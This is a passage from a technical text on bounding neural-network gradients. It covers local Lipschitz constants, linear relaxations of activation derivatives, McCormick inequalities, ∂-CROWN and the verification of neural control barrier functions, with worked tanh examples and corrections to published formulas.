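For the tanh example around x₀ = 0, the interval pass gives L(t) = tanh²(t). With R = 1, the simple product bounds the change in h by 0.580, and the integral bounds it by 1 − tanh(1) = 0.238. The true maximum is 0.163. In practice, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh bounded the integral from above using 30 steps.

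### Relaxing the gradient computation

RecurJac still uses plain intervals for entries whose sign is unknown. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces these intervals with linear bounds. It adds the gradient computation and the norm to the network's computation graph, then bounds the norm with a CROWN-style pass.

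The difficult operation is the product Jδ, where J is an entry of the gradient between L < 0 and U > 0, and δ is the derivative of an unstable ReLU, between 0 and 1. For a given J, the product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). The upper limit is simply the ReLU of J, and the lower limit is the same shape upside down. Each has a chord that bounds it:

−L/(U − L) · (J − U) ≤ Jδ ≤ U/(U − L) · (J − L).

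Shi and colleagues proved that no other linear bounds in J are tighter. If J lies in [−1.5, 1.5], the linear bounds are (J − 1.5)/2 and (J + 1.5)/2, which are 1.5 apart, whereas RecurJac's constant bounds, −1.5 and 1.5, are 3 apart. The linear bounds also keep J as a variable, so it can cancel with other terms.

For other activations, δ has a different range and the limits look like a leaky ReLU instead, but the method works the same way.

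Like α,β-CROWN, the method can split unstable ReLUs, which fixes their derivatives at 0 or 1. In the two-neuron network, splitting the first ReLU lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant from 3 to 2, which is the exact value. If the first ReLU is active and the second has derivative δ, the gradient is (1 + δ, 1 − δ). Both entries are non-negative, so their absolute values sum to 2. If the first is inactive, the gradient is (δ, −δ) and the sum is at most 2.

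The bounds on individual entries can also show that the output increases with a given input, which is true if the corresponding entry is positive throughout the region. Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, varying one feature at a time over its full range. They proved that the score rises with age for 40 of 100 people and with weekly working hours for 98. RecurJac's bounds proved this for 32 and 95 people, respectively.

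### Comparison with exact values

Jordan and Dimakis computed exact Lipschitz constants with LipMIP, which translates the network and its gradient computation into a mixed-integer programme, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables indicate whether each ReLU is on or off. The table shows how far other methods were from the exact ℓ∞ constant. The digit classifiers distinguish ones from sevens and have three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Their constants are computed over balls of radius 0.1. The synthetic networks have hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and their constants are computed over the whole unit cube.

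| Method | Certified? | Error, digits | Error, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER (sampled gradients) | no | −37% | +28% |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | yes | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | yes | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP (semidefinite programme) | yes | +114% | +39% |
| Product of weight norms | yes | +213% | +997% |

Fast-Lip took about two milliseconds on the digit networks, and LipMIP averaged 69 seconds. CLEVER's result on the same networks shows the danger of sampling, because a constant that is too small gives a certified radius that is too large. LipSDP computes a global constant, which probably explains why it compares badly on small balls and well on the whole cube.

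Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison on small networks trained on synthetic data with 16 inputs. The networks in the first three rows have 32 neurons per hidden layer, and the others have 64. Dashes mark cases that LipMIP could not finish in 1,000 seconds.

| Network | Ball radius | Exact | Weight norms | RecurJac | Shi et al. | Shi et al., with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.1 | 15.42 | 29.25 | 15.45 | 16.00 | 15.42 |
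| 4 layers | 0.1 | 12.32 | 36.99 | 13.95 | 13.24 | 12.36 |
| 8 layers | 0.1 | – | 180.87 | 195.16 | 35.64 | 30.32 |
| 3 layers | 0.05 | 15.71 | 33.02 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 3 layers | 0.2 | – | 33.02 | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

When the network is shallow and the ball is small, all the local methods come close to the exact value. RecurJac gives a tighter bound than the linear relaxation on the two-layer network, so tighter bounds on each product do not guarantee a tighter final result. With more layers or a larger ball, more ReLUs become unstable and the bounds quickly loosen. In two cases, RecurJac's local constant is larger than the product of weight norms, a bound that holds for all inputs.

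The new method also scaled to convolutional networks that earlier methods could not handle, but the constants were very large. For a six-layer classifier of colour photographs, the average constant was about 1.05 million, compared with 12.5 million for RecurJac's relaxation and 365 million for the product of norms. With a constant of a million, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.00001.

Any fast method must give loose bounds on some networks. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

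### Newer methods and what they leave open

*ExLipBaB* (2026) uses branch and bound to compute exact Lipschitz constants for networks with piecewise linear activations, including GroupSort, which sorts small groups of neurons. If stopped early, it returns an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. Exact methods like this suit small networks.

For larger networks, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) combines the derivative ranges for a given region with matrix conditions similar to LipSDP's. It works layer by layer, so its computation grows only linearly with depth. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) also narrows the derivative ranges of tanh neurons to get tighter Lipschitz constants for networks that process sequences.

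But combining the ranges better cannot close the gap in the tanh example. If all we know is that one derivative lies in [0.420, 1] and the other in [0.786, 1], then h′ could be −0.580, and every sound bound must allow for that. The linear relaxation of Shi and colleagues gives the same interval as the plain backward pass here, because with one hidden layer the entries it would relax are the output weights, which are constants. To do better without splitting, a method must track how both derivatives depend on x, as Vertovec and colleagues do with gradient bounds that are linear functions of the input.

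## Linear bounds on the gradient

CROWN bounds each activation function σ between two lines, but the gradient contains the derivative σ′, which needs its own linear bounds. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of different layers, which all vary with the input. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, and CROWN's backward pass can propagate only linear functions, so each such product also needs a linear relaxation.

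### Lines for the derivative of an activation

The recipe that Kern and colleagues use for σ also works for σ′. Fix a slope m, and let c and C be the smallest and largest values of σ′(y) − my on the neuron's range [l, u]. Then, for every y in the range,

my + c ≤ σ′(y) ≤ my + C.

The extremes lie at l, at u or at a point where σ″(y) = m. For tanh, with t = tanh(y), the second derivative is −2t(1 − t²), so these points satisfy

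2t³ − 2t = m.

At most two solutions lie between −1 and 1, so a program has to compare at most four values. The derivative of tanh is a bell-shaped curve that bends downward between −0.658 and 0.658 and upward outside that interval. The recipe gives valid lines for any range on this curve.

Vertovec and colleagues take the slope of the chord, m = (σ′(u) − σ′(l))/(u − l). On [0, 1] this is −0.580, and the equation has the solutions y = 0.336 and y = 1.093, of which only the first is in the range. The value of σ′(y) − my is 1 at both ends and 1.090 at y = 0.336, so

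1 − 0.580y ≤ sech²(y) ≤ 1.090 − 0.580y.

On [0, 1/2], the same steps give

1 − 0.427y ≤ sech²(y) ≤ 1.047 − 0.427y.

These numbers are rounded to three decimals. A verifier would have to round its lines outward.

On narrow ranges, linear bounds are much tighter than constant bounds. Over a range of width w, the derivative of tanh can vary by up to about 0.77w, but it differs from its chord by at most w²/4. For w = 0.1, these limits are 0.077 and 0.0025.

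### The tanh example with lines

For h(x) = tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x/2) on [0, 1], the derivative is

h′(x) = sech²(x) − sech²(x/2),

and intervals gave the bounds −0.580 and 0.214. The second neuron's pre-activation is x/2, so its lines become 1 − 0.214x and 1.047 − 0.214x. For an upper bound on h′, take the upper line of the first term and the lower line of the second. For a lower bound, do the opposite:

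h′(x) ≤ (1.090 − 0.580x) − (1 − 0.214x) = 0.090 − 0.366x,

h′(x) ≥ (1 − 0.580x) − (1.047 − 0.214x) = −0.047 − 0.366x.

Before rounding, the extremes are −0.414 and 0.090. These bounds are tighter than the intervals because both terms are now functions of the same x, so their slopes partly cancel.

Since every slope gives valid lines, we can also choose a different slope for each line. For the upper bound, we give the first neuron's upper line the slope −0.214 so that x cancels. The line is then 1.012 − 0.214x, which gives h′(x) ≤ 0.012. For the lower bound, we use the tangent to sech²(x/2) at x = 1 as the second neuron's upper line. The smallest value of the bound is then −0.366, which is the exact minimum of h′(x).

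| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.580 | 0.214 |
| Intervals, split at x = 0.5 | −0.520 | 0.060 |
| Lines with chord slopes | −0.414 | 0.090 |
| Lines with chord slopes, split at x = 0.5 | −0.383 | 0.047 |
| Lines with the best slopes | −0.366 | 0.012 |
| True range | −0.366 | 0 |

No choice of lines can bring the upper bound down to 0. Both terms equal 1 at x = 0, so a bound of 0 would require the upper line of the first and the lower line of the second to pass through 1 there. Because sech² is flat at 0, the upper line could not slope downward, while the lower line would have to. Their difference would be positive for every x > 0. Splitting doesn't help, because the piece that starts at 0 always has this problem. The same difficulty arises in Lyapunov proofs at the equilibrium, where the quantity to be bounded is zero. Li and colleagues therefore allow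 a small positive tolerance in their discrete-time example.

### McCormick's four inequalities

With one hidden layer, the gradient is a weighted sum of derivatives and contains no products. With two or more, each term multiplies a derivative from one layer by a derivative from another. The McCormick relaxation bounds a product uv, with u between u̲ and ū and v between v̲ and v̄, by four linear functions:

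uv ≥ u̲v + v̲u − u̲v̲,

uv ≥ ūv + v̄u − ūv̄,

uv ≤ ūv + v̲u − ūv̲,

uv ≤ u̲v + v̄u − u̲v̄.

Each inequality follows from multiplying two factors whose signs we know. For example, expanding (ū − u)(v̄ − v) ≥ 0 gives the second.

Suppose u lies in [0.4, 1] and v in [−2, 3]. At u = 0.7 and v = 1, the product is 0.7, the two lower bounds are −0.2 and 0.1, and the two upper bounds are 1.6 and 1.3. Without the relaxation, we would know only that the product lies between −2 and 3.

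The error of the first inequality is (u − u̲)(v − v̲), which can be as large as the product of the widths of the two ranges, here 0.6 · 5 = 3. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the largest error to a quarter. At any point, the better of the two lower bounds is off by at most a quarter of the product of the widths, or 0.75 here.

A backward pass needs a single lower bound, so Vertovec and colleagues take a weighted average of the two lower bounds, with weight η on the first and 1 − η on the second. Every η from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, just as every lower slope from 0 to 1 does for a ReLU. They use η = 1/2 in all their experiments and note that projected gradient descent could optimise it.

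### From the last layer to the input

Theorem 6 of Vertovec and colleagues states that, on every region, each entry of the gradient lies between two linear functions of x. The proof shows how to compute these functions.

The interval backward pass stores two numbers for each entry of Gₖ, the row vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations zₖ. Theorem 6 uses two linear functions of the pre-activations yₖ₊₁ instead. To get from Gₖ to Gₖ₋₁, it takes three steps:

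1. Rewrite the bounds on Gₖ in terms of yₖ. Since yₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁σ(yₖ) + bₖ₊₁, CROWN's lines for σ give linear bounds on yₖ₊₁ in terms of yₖ. Where a coefficient of yₖ₊₁ is positive, a lower bound on Gₖ uses the lower bound on yₖ₊₁, and where it is negative, the upper bound.
2. Relax the products. Entry j of Gₖ₋₁ is the sum, over all neurons p in layer k, of entry p of Gₖ times σ′(yₖ,ₚ) times the weight from j to p. The derivative lines, multiplied by the weight, bound the last two factors together. A McCormick relaxation then handles their product with the entry of Gₖ.
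3. Replace both factors with their linear bounds in yₖ, choosing the lower or upper one by the sign of its coefficient, and add up the results.

The first round is simpler because Gₘ₋₁ = Wₘ is constant and needs neither rewriting nor a McCormick relaxation. The procedure ends with linear bounds in y₁. Substituting y₁ = W₁x + b₁ into these bounds adds no error, because the equality is exact.

The function N(x) = tanh(tanh(x)) on [0, 1] is small enough to follow by hand. Its pre-activations are y₁ = x and y₂ = tanh(y₁), which lies in [0, 0.762], and its derivative is σ′(y₂) · σ′(y₁). The lines for the last hidden layer are

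1 − 0.541y₂ ≤ σ′(y₂) ≤ 1.078 − 0.541y₂.

To rewrite them in terms of y₁, use

0.762y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.762y₁ + 0.082.

The slope −0.541 is negative, so the lower bound on σ′(y₂) needs the upper bound on y₂:

0.956 − 0.412y₁ ≤ σ′(y₂) ≤ 1.078 − 0.412y₁.

The ranges of the two factors are [0.588, 1] for σ′(y₂) and [0.420, 1] for σ′(y₁). With η = 1/2, the McCormick lower bound is

σ′(y₂)σ′(y₁) ≥ 0.794σ′(y₁) + 0.710σ′(y₂) − 0.623.

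Inserting the lower lines for both derivatives, and doing the same for the upper bound, gives

0.849 − 0.753x ≤ N′(x) ≤ 1.126 − 0.753x.

The smallest and largest values of these bounds are 0.096 and 1.126. The interval pass gives the exact range, [0.247, 1], because both factors decrease as x grows, so they reach their largest values together at x = 0 and their smallest together at x = 1.

The linear bounds are more useful when the gradient is part of a larger expression, as it is in a safety condition. They are 0.277 apart at every x, whereas the interval has width 0.753. If a certificate adds 0.35x² to N, the derivative increases by 0.7x, and intervals bound the new derivative by [0.247, 1.700]. In the linear bounds, 0.7x cancels most of −0.753x, which leaves [0.796, 1.126]. The true range is about [0.93, 1.07].

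### Two printed formulas to correct

Vertovec and colleagues presented the published version at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026. Two of its formulas are not sound as printed.

For a tanh neuron whose range straddles zero, the appendix gives the tangent at l as the lower line and the tangent at u as the upper line. On [−1, 2] both are valid. On [−0.1, 3], however, the tangent at l = −0.1 has a slope of 0.990 and reaches 2.97 at y = 3, where tanh is 0.995. Fixing the slope first avoids the problem. With m = 0.353, the recipe gives

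0.353y − 0.065 ≤ tanh(y) ≤ 0.353y + 0.413.

The tangent construction in the original CROWN paper is also sound here.

The second formula substitutes bounds on the next pre-activation into the derivative lines. As printed, it always pairs a lower derivative line with the lower bound on yₖ₊₁. This is correct only if the line's slope is non-negative, but for tanh the slope is negative on any range to the right of zero.

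For example, let y₂ = 1 + tanh(y₁) with y₁ in [0, 1]. Then y₂ lies in [1, 1.762], and 0.782 − 0.405y₂ is a valid lower line for σ′(y₂). The linear bounds on y₂ are 1 + 0.761y₁ and 1.083 + 0.761y₁. At y₁ = 0.38, σ′(y₂) is 0.231. The printed formula uses the lower bound on y₂ and gives 0.260, which is above 0.231 and so is not a valid lower bound. Using the upper bound on y₂ gives 0.226, which is valid.

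Neither error implies that the experiments' code is wrong, since it may use the correct rules. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) already includes the split by sign in its formulas for ∂-CROWN, an earlier method.

### Earlier interval methods

Vertovec and colleagues drew on *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker and colleagues, 2022), which bounds the gradient with two interval passes, one forward and one backward. The bounds hold for all inputs in a box and all weights in a given range. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses the same kind of bounds and states that they take no more than four times the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass, because multiplying two intervals means comparing the four products of their endpoints.

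A partial improvement is to use linear bounds only in the forward pass. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) does this to bound how far corrupted training data can change a model. CROWN-style bounds give tighter pre-activation ranges, and interval arithmetic then bounds the gradient in the backward pass. This would not help in the tanh example, where the pre-activation ranges are already exact and all the error comes from combining the derivatives.

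### ∂-CROWN and physics-informed networks

Eiras and colleagues developed ∂-CROWN for a different application. A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution u of a partial differential equation. Training minimises the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. For Burgers' equation, a standard model in fluid dynamics, the residual is

∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x².

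A certified bound on the residual over all times and positions therefore needs bounds on first and second derivatives.

For the first derivatives, ∂-CROWN relaxes σ′ with lines and relaxes products with McCormick inequalities, as Theorem 6 does. But it applies the chain rule from the input side, tracking how each layer's activations change with one input coordinate. It therefore needs a separate run for each coordinate, whereas the recursion of Vertovec and colleagues handles all input coordinates for one output together.

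The second derivatives come from applying the product rule to each layer:

∂²zₖ/∂x² = σ″(yₖ) · (Wₖ · ∂zₖ₋₁/∂x)² + σ′(yₖ) · Wₖ · ∂²zₖ₋₁/∂x²,

where the square and the products with σ″ and σ′ apply entry by entry. This requires lines for σ″ and more McCormick relaxations. A final round of McCormick relaxations handles products in the equation itself, such as u · ∂u/∂x.

∂-CROWN saves time by reusing the linear bounds that CROWN has already computed for each pre-activation yₖ. When a line bounding a derivative contains yₖ, ∂-CROWN substitutes these bounds instead of tracing yₖ back through all earlier layers, as a full backward pass would. With L layers, this reduces the number of layer steps for the derivatives from order L² to order L. However, the reuse loses some cancellation. If several derivatives depend on the same earlier neuron with opposite signs, a full pass adds up their coefficients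 before relaxing that neuron, whereas ∂-CROWN relaxes it separately for each derivative.

A single set of bounds over the whole domain is too loose to be useful, so Eiras and colleagues split the domain into boxes. Their program repeatedly picks the box with the largest gap between the certified bound and the most extreme sampled value, and divides that box into equal parts. They tested four networks with tanh activations and between five and eight hidden layers, using two million splits for each residual. The table gives the largest squared residual.

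| Equation | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last row is a strong argument for certified bounds. With 10,000 samples, the diffusion–sorption network appeared accurate, but sampling a million points revealed a squared residual about 19,000 times larger. The certified bound shows that the true maximum is not much larger than that. For the first two equations, the bound is six to seven times the largest sampled value, so the true maximum is less certain. A small residual does not guarantee a small error in the solution, although the two were correlated in the networks that Eiras and colleagues trained for Burgers' equation.

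They also compared three methods on the Burgers residual, with 10,000 seconds for each. With intervals, they processed five million splits and certified a bound of 2,780. With auto_LiRPA, which uses full backward passes, they processed 19,000 splits and reached 178. With ∂-CROWN, they processed 130,000 and reached 13.0. ∂-CROWN's bounds on each box are slightly looser than auto_LiRPA's, but it did better overall because it spent less time on each box. Even so, its result was about 700 times the largest sampled value. The tests ran on a laptop's processor, so they do not show how the methods compare on graphics hardware, where auto_LiRPA can bound many boxes at once.

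### Adding the gradient to the computation graph

auto_LiRPA doesn't need a separate theorem for gradients. It adds the gradient computation to the network's graph as further operations and bounds the larger graph with its usual backward pass. In the code, a user marks where the gradient is needed with an operation called JacobianOP, and the library inserts the corresponding nodes.

Shi and colleagues build this extended graph by going through the original graph from the output to the input, as automatic differentiation does, and adding one node for every step of the chain rule. The new nodes also receive the pre-activations from the original graph, because the derivatives depend on them. Just as CROWN needs a range for every pre-activation, bounding the extended graph requires a range for every intermediate entry of the Jacobian. These ranges come from extra backward passes that start from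 those entries.

The advantage of this method is that it works for any architecture the library supports, including convolutional networks. The extended graph can also contain the system's dynamics, so a single pass bounds the gradient times the dynamics. The method can also use slope optimisation and branch-and-bound.

The extra relaxations and passes take time. On a three-layer handwritten-digit classifier, Shi and colleagues' method took 5 seconds per image and gave an average upper bound of 688 on the Lipschitz constant, while RecurJac took 0.2 seconds and gave 1,091. Adding branch and bound lowered the new method's bound to 397 but increased the time to 52 seconds. On a small convolutional network, however, the new method was faster, taking 8 seconds to RecurJac's 115, because RecurJac's implementation first had to convert the convolutions into dense layers.

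### Cost and depth

The recursion of Theorem 6 takes little computation compared with CROWN itself. With n neurons per layer and one output, Gₖ has n entries, and each bound on an entry has n coefficients. Rewriting these bounds for the previous layer and multiplying by that layer's Jacobian each take about n³ multiplications, so m layers take about mn³. Computing CROWN's ranges for all the pre-activations takes up to m²n³. Vertovec and colleagues avoid this larger computation by carrying the bounds forward from the corners of each region. This is fast when the system has few state variables, but the resulting ranges are usually looser.

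Looseness is a bigger problem than the computation needed for a single pass. Each layer adds new derivative lines, another substitution and another product, and the earlier errors pass through all of them. The table shows this effect as tanh is nested more deeply, giving bounds on the derivative for x in [0, 1] with chord slopes and η = 1/2.

| Function | Linear bounds | Gap | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
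| tanh(x) | 1 − 0.580x and 1.090 − 0.580x | 0.090 | [0.420, 1] |
| tanh(tanh(x)) | 0.849 − 0.753x and 1.126 − 0.753x | 0.277 | [0.247, 1] |
| tanh(tanh(tanh(x))) | 0.721 − 0.832x and 1.146 − 0.832x | 0.425 | [0.168, 1] |

With three layers, the linear lower bound drops to −0.111 at x = 1, so it no longer proves that the function increases, although the interval bounds do. Choosing η = 1 throughout instead of 1/2 gives the lower bound 0.570 − 0.428x, which never falls below 0.141. A verifier can also compute both linear and interval bounds and use the tighter one, since both are sound.

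Eiras and colleagues expect a similar loss for higher derivatives, because differentiating again has much the same effect as making the network deeper. Even with only first and second derivatives to bound, they needed about two million splits to bring the Burgers and Schrödinger bounds within a factor of ten of the sampled values.

### Unstable ReLUs

For ReLU networks, linear bounds lose much of their advantage over intervals. Vertovec and colleagues bound the derivative of an unstable neuron with the constant lines 0 and 1, which is equivalent to using the interval [0, 1].

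When l < 0 < u, the sloping lines y/u and 1 − y/l also bound the ReLU's derivative from below and above. But the derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at y = 0, so any valid upper line is at least 1 above any valid lower line there. Splitting the region shrinks the gap for tanh, but for a ReLU the gap at zero stays at 1 until the neuron becomes stable. If a region contains a kink of the network, at least one neuron stays unstable however small the region is.

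The McCormick relaxation of a single product can still be as tight as the one that Shi and colleagues use. Let J be an entry of the gradient between −1.5 and 1.5, and let δ be the derivative of an unstable ReLU. With η = 1/2, the terms in δ cancel, and both methods give

J/2 − 0.75 ≤ Jδ ≤ J/2 + 0.75.

If the range of J is not centred on zero, η = 1/2 gives looser bounds. For J between −1 and 3, the McCormick lower bound is J/2 − 1.5, while the other method gives J/4 − 0.75, which is tighter except at J = 3, where the two are equal. With η = 3/4, δ cancels again and the two lower bounds are the same.

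The two methods also treat J differently. The recursion of Theorem 6 replaces J with its own bounds in terms of yₖ. When every derivative line is constant, these bounds are constants, and so are the final bounds on the gradient. Shi and colleagues keep J as a variable, so it can still cancel with other terms. Their relaxation is therefore better for ReLU networks, while separate lines for σ′ are useful when the activation is smooth.

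## Verifying a neural control barrier function with linear gradient bounds

Linear bounds on a network's gradient are one part of a safety proof in continuous time. The proof also requires bounds on the dynamics, on the product of gradient and dynamics, and on what the control can add. Vertovec and colleagues bound each of these with linear functions of the state and add the bounds together. Evaluating the sum a few times can then certify a whole region.

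### The condition for a system with a control

Many machines obey equations of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f is the drift, the motion without any control, and g(x) determines how strongly each control acts in the state x. Such a system is control-affine, because the control u enters linearly. The force on a cart, for example, enters its acceleration this way, even when the rest of the equation is nonlinear. Each control has limits, so u must come from a box U.

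A control barrier function h has to meet two requirements. It must be negative at every unsafe state, and wherever h(x) ≥ 0 it must satisfy

sup over u in U of [∇h(x) · f(x) + ∇h(x) · g(x)u] ≥ −α h(x)

for some α > 0. In words, at least one permitted control must keep h from falling faster than α h. Different states may need different controls.

The condition implies that the set where h ≥ 0 is control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some admissible control keeps the system there. If the system starts where h > 0, the argument is the same as for a system without a control. If it starts on the boundary, the argument also requires the gradient of h to be non-zero there. In both cases, the control must depend on the state regularly enough for the differential equation to have a well-defined solution. Li and colleagues also require the set to lie inside the box under examination,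 since the system could otherwise leave through the edge of the box.

The proof does not supply a controller, but h can serve as a safety filter for one. At each moment, the filter replaces the controller's output with the nearest control that satisfies the inequality. The inequality is linear in u, so finding that control means solving a small quadratic programme.

A one-dimensional system is enough to follow the whole calculation. Let

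dx/dt = x² + u, with u between −1 and 1,

and let the states from 3/4 upward be unsafe. Without control, x grows without limit from any positive start. The candidate h(x) = 1/2 − tanh(x) is a network with a single neuron. It is non-negative for x up to 0.549 and negative at every unsafe state. Its gradient is −sech²(x), so with α = 1 the condition requires some u for which

−sech²(x) · (x² + u) + 1/2 − tanh(x) ≥ 0.

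For negative x, u = −1 always satisfies this condition, and for x > 1 the function h is negative. That leaves the interval [0, 1] to check.

### Linear bounds on the dynamics

A first-order Taylor expansion turns the drift into a linear function plus a remainder. For an expansion point c,

f(x) = f(c) + ∇f(c)(x − c) + remainder.

If f is twice differentiable, each component of the remainder equals ½(x − c)ᵀH(x − c), where H is the matrix of that component's second derivatives at some point of the region. Bounds on the second derivatives therefore give lower and upper bounds on each component. These form a remainder box, which the verifier adds to the linear function. The same method works for g.

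In the example, the expansion of x² around c = 1/2 is

x² = x − 1/4 + (x − 1/2)².

On [0, 1] the last term lies between 0 and 1/4, so

x − 1/4 ≤ x² ≤ x.

Both lines have the same slope. The gap between them is a quarter of the interval's squared width, so halving the interval divides the gap by four.

Vertovec and colleagues expand around the centre of each region. They bound the quadratic term by writing it in Bernstein form, in which a polynomial's smallest and largest coefficients enclose its range. In their appendix, they compute the lower end of the remainder by multiplying the smallest coefficient by the smallest second derivative, and the upper end by multiplying the largest coefficient by the largest second derivative. As printed, this rule fails for functions that bend downward. For −x² on [0, 1], the remainder lies between −1/4 and 0, but the rule gives 1/4 as the lower end and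 −1/4 as the upper end. Taking the smallest and largest of all four products gives [−1/4, 1/4], which is sound but loose at the upper end.

The dynamics do not have to be given by a formula. If f or g is a neural network, linear bound propagation gives its linear bounds directly. For other functions, a local Lipschitz constant is enough to compute bounds, although they are usually wider.

### Gradient times dynamics

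The drift term ∇h · f is a sum of products, one for each state variable. Both factors of each product now have linear bounds, and a McCormick relaxation combines them, as it does for the products inside the gradient.

For the example, the chord-slope lines for sech² on [0, 1] give

−1.090 + 0.580x ≤ h′(x) ≤ −1 + 0.580x.

The gradient therefore lies in [−1.090, −0.420]. The lines for x² give the range [−0.25, 1]. Averaging the two McCormick lower bounds with equal weights yields

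h′(x) · x² ≥ −0.755 · x² + 0.375 · h′(x) + 0.074.

The coefficient of x² is negative, so its upper line, x, takes its place. The coefficient of h′ is positive, so its lower line does. The result is

h′(x) · x² ≥ −0.335 − 0.537x.

At x = 1 the true product is −0.42 and the bound is −0.87. Most of that gap comes from the width of the region.

### The control term

Each control uⱼ contributes a term vⱼuⱼ, where vⱼ is the inner product of ∇h with column j of g. The same relaxations give linear lower and upper bounds on vⱼ. At a single state, the best control is always at one end of its range, because the expression is linear in uⱼ. Over a region, the sign of vⱼ may be uncertain, so the same end may not be best at every state.

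Suppose v lies between −2 and 1, and u between −1 and 1. With u = 1, the term is v, which is at least −2. With u = −1, it is −v, which is at least −1. Either control is available, so the better of the two guarantees holds:

sup over u of vu ≥ max(−2, −1) = −1.

The formula Vertovec and colleagues print for this step appears to pair the lower bound of v with both ends of the control range, which here would give max(2, −2) = 2. This is not a valid lower bound, because v could be 0, and then no control contributes anything. Multiplying by a negative control reverses the inequality, so a negative control must be paired with the upper bound of v.

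For any fixed control u, including those between the extremes, the corrected rule uses u times the lower bound of v if u ≥ 0, and u times the upper bound if u < 0. In the case above, u = 0 guarantees a contribution of exactly 0, which is better than −1 and is the best possible guarantee for this range of v. The extreme controls are enough to find the supremum at one state, but may not give the best bound for a region.

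A second mistake is possible when v varies with the state. Let v = x for x in [−1, 1], and suppose the other terms of the condition add up to −1/2 everywhere. The control u = −1 contributes 1 at x = −1, and u = 1 contributes 1 at x = 1, so the condition holds at both ends with a value of 1/2. But at x = 0 its value is −1/2, so it fails there. Checking the ends of a region with a different control at each end therefore doesn't show that the condition holds in between.

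The safest approach is therefore to fix one control for the whole region before checking the region. Zhang and colleagues do this in LightCROWN, which tries each extreme control and requires one that works throughout the region. Li and colleagues instead keep the maximum over the extreme controls as an operation in the computation graph. A verifier that bounds this maximum from below by a weighted average of its arguments in effect also chooses one control, possibly one between the extremes.

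A region where v changes sign can fail this test even if the condition holds at every state, because states with positive v and states with negative v may need opposite controls. Splitting the region solves this as long as the condition holds with some margin. Near points where v is zero, the control contributes almost nothing, so the other terms have to be positive on their own.

In the example, v is h′, which is always negative. The control u = −1 is therefore best everywhere and contributes

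−h′(x) ≥ 1 − 0.580x.

### The linear surrogate

The last term of the condition is α h itself, for which CROWN's bounds are available. With the tangent to tanh at x = 1/2, the example has

h(x) ≥ 0.431 − 0.786x.

Adding the drift, control and barrier terms, without intermediate rounding, gives a linear lower bound on the left side of the condition:

1.096 − 1.904x.

Vertovec and colleagues call the condition built from such bounds a linear surrogate. If the surrogate holds on a region, so does the original condition.

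A linear function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a corner. A simplex is the n-dimensional counterpart of a triangle (an interval in one dimension, a tetrahedron in three). It has n + 1 corners, so checking the surrogate takes n + 1 evaluations.

A region that contains no unsafe states passes if either of two tests succeeds:

- The upper bound on h is negative at every corner. The whole region then lies outside the set, and the inequality need not hold there.
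- The lower bound on the inequality is non-negative at every corner.

For unsafe states, only the first test counts.

On [0, 1], the surrogate is 1.10 at the left end and −0.81 at the right end, so the second test fails. The first fails too, because h is 0.5 at x = 0. The verifier cuts the interval in half and repeats the whole calculation on each piece, with new lines for tanh, its derivative and x²:

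| Interval | Surrogate at the left end | Surrogate at the right end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1.10 | −0.81 | split |
| [0, 1/2] | 1.46 | 0.56 | condition proved |
| [1/2, 1] | 0.46 | −0.44 | split |
| [1/2, 3/4] | 0.59 | 0.09 | condition proved |
| [3/4, 1] | not needed | not needed | h is at most −0.135 |

Five regions complete the proof that some control keeps x at or below 0.549.

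The same test has to succeed at all corners. On [0, 1], the inequality's bound is positive at the left end and h is negative at the right end, but neither bound proves the condition for x between about 0.58 and 0.66. A verifier that accepted one test at some corners and the other test at the rest could therefore certify a false condition.

A sharper check uses the upper bound on h to discard the part of a region outside the set, much as relaxed clipping discards inputs for which the property already holds. On [1/2, 1], the upper line for h is 0.337 − 0.599x, so h can be non-negative only for x up to 0.563. The surrogate there is 1.352 − 1.793x, which stays positive up to 0.754. Every state in the interval therefore either lies outside the set or has a positive surrogate, so the second split was unnecessary and three regions would have been enough. In higher dimensions, the check is a small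 linear programme that tests whether two linear inequalities can hold together on a simplex.

### Splitting simplices along their longest edge

Vertovec and colleagues cover the state space with simplices rather than the boxes that most verifiers split. They argue that boxes suit this problem poorly because the barrier condition couples several state variables nonlinearly, which makes it hard to tell which side of a box to cut. When the check on a simplex is inconclusive, they cut the simplex at the midpoint of its longest edge and join that point to every corner not on that edge. This produces two simplices of equal volume.

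For example, one diagonal cuts a square into two right-angled triangles. The diagonal is the longest edge of each, and cutting each triangle from the midpoint of that edge to the opposite corner gives two smaller triangles of the same shape. Two rounds of cuts turn each triangle into four, with edges half as long. No piece becomes long and thin, and the cuts run diagonally as well as parallel to the axes.

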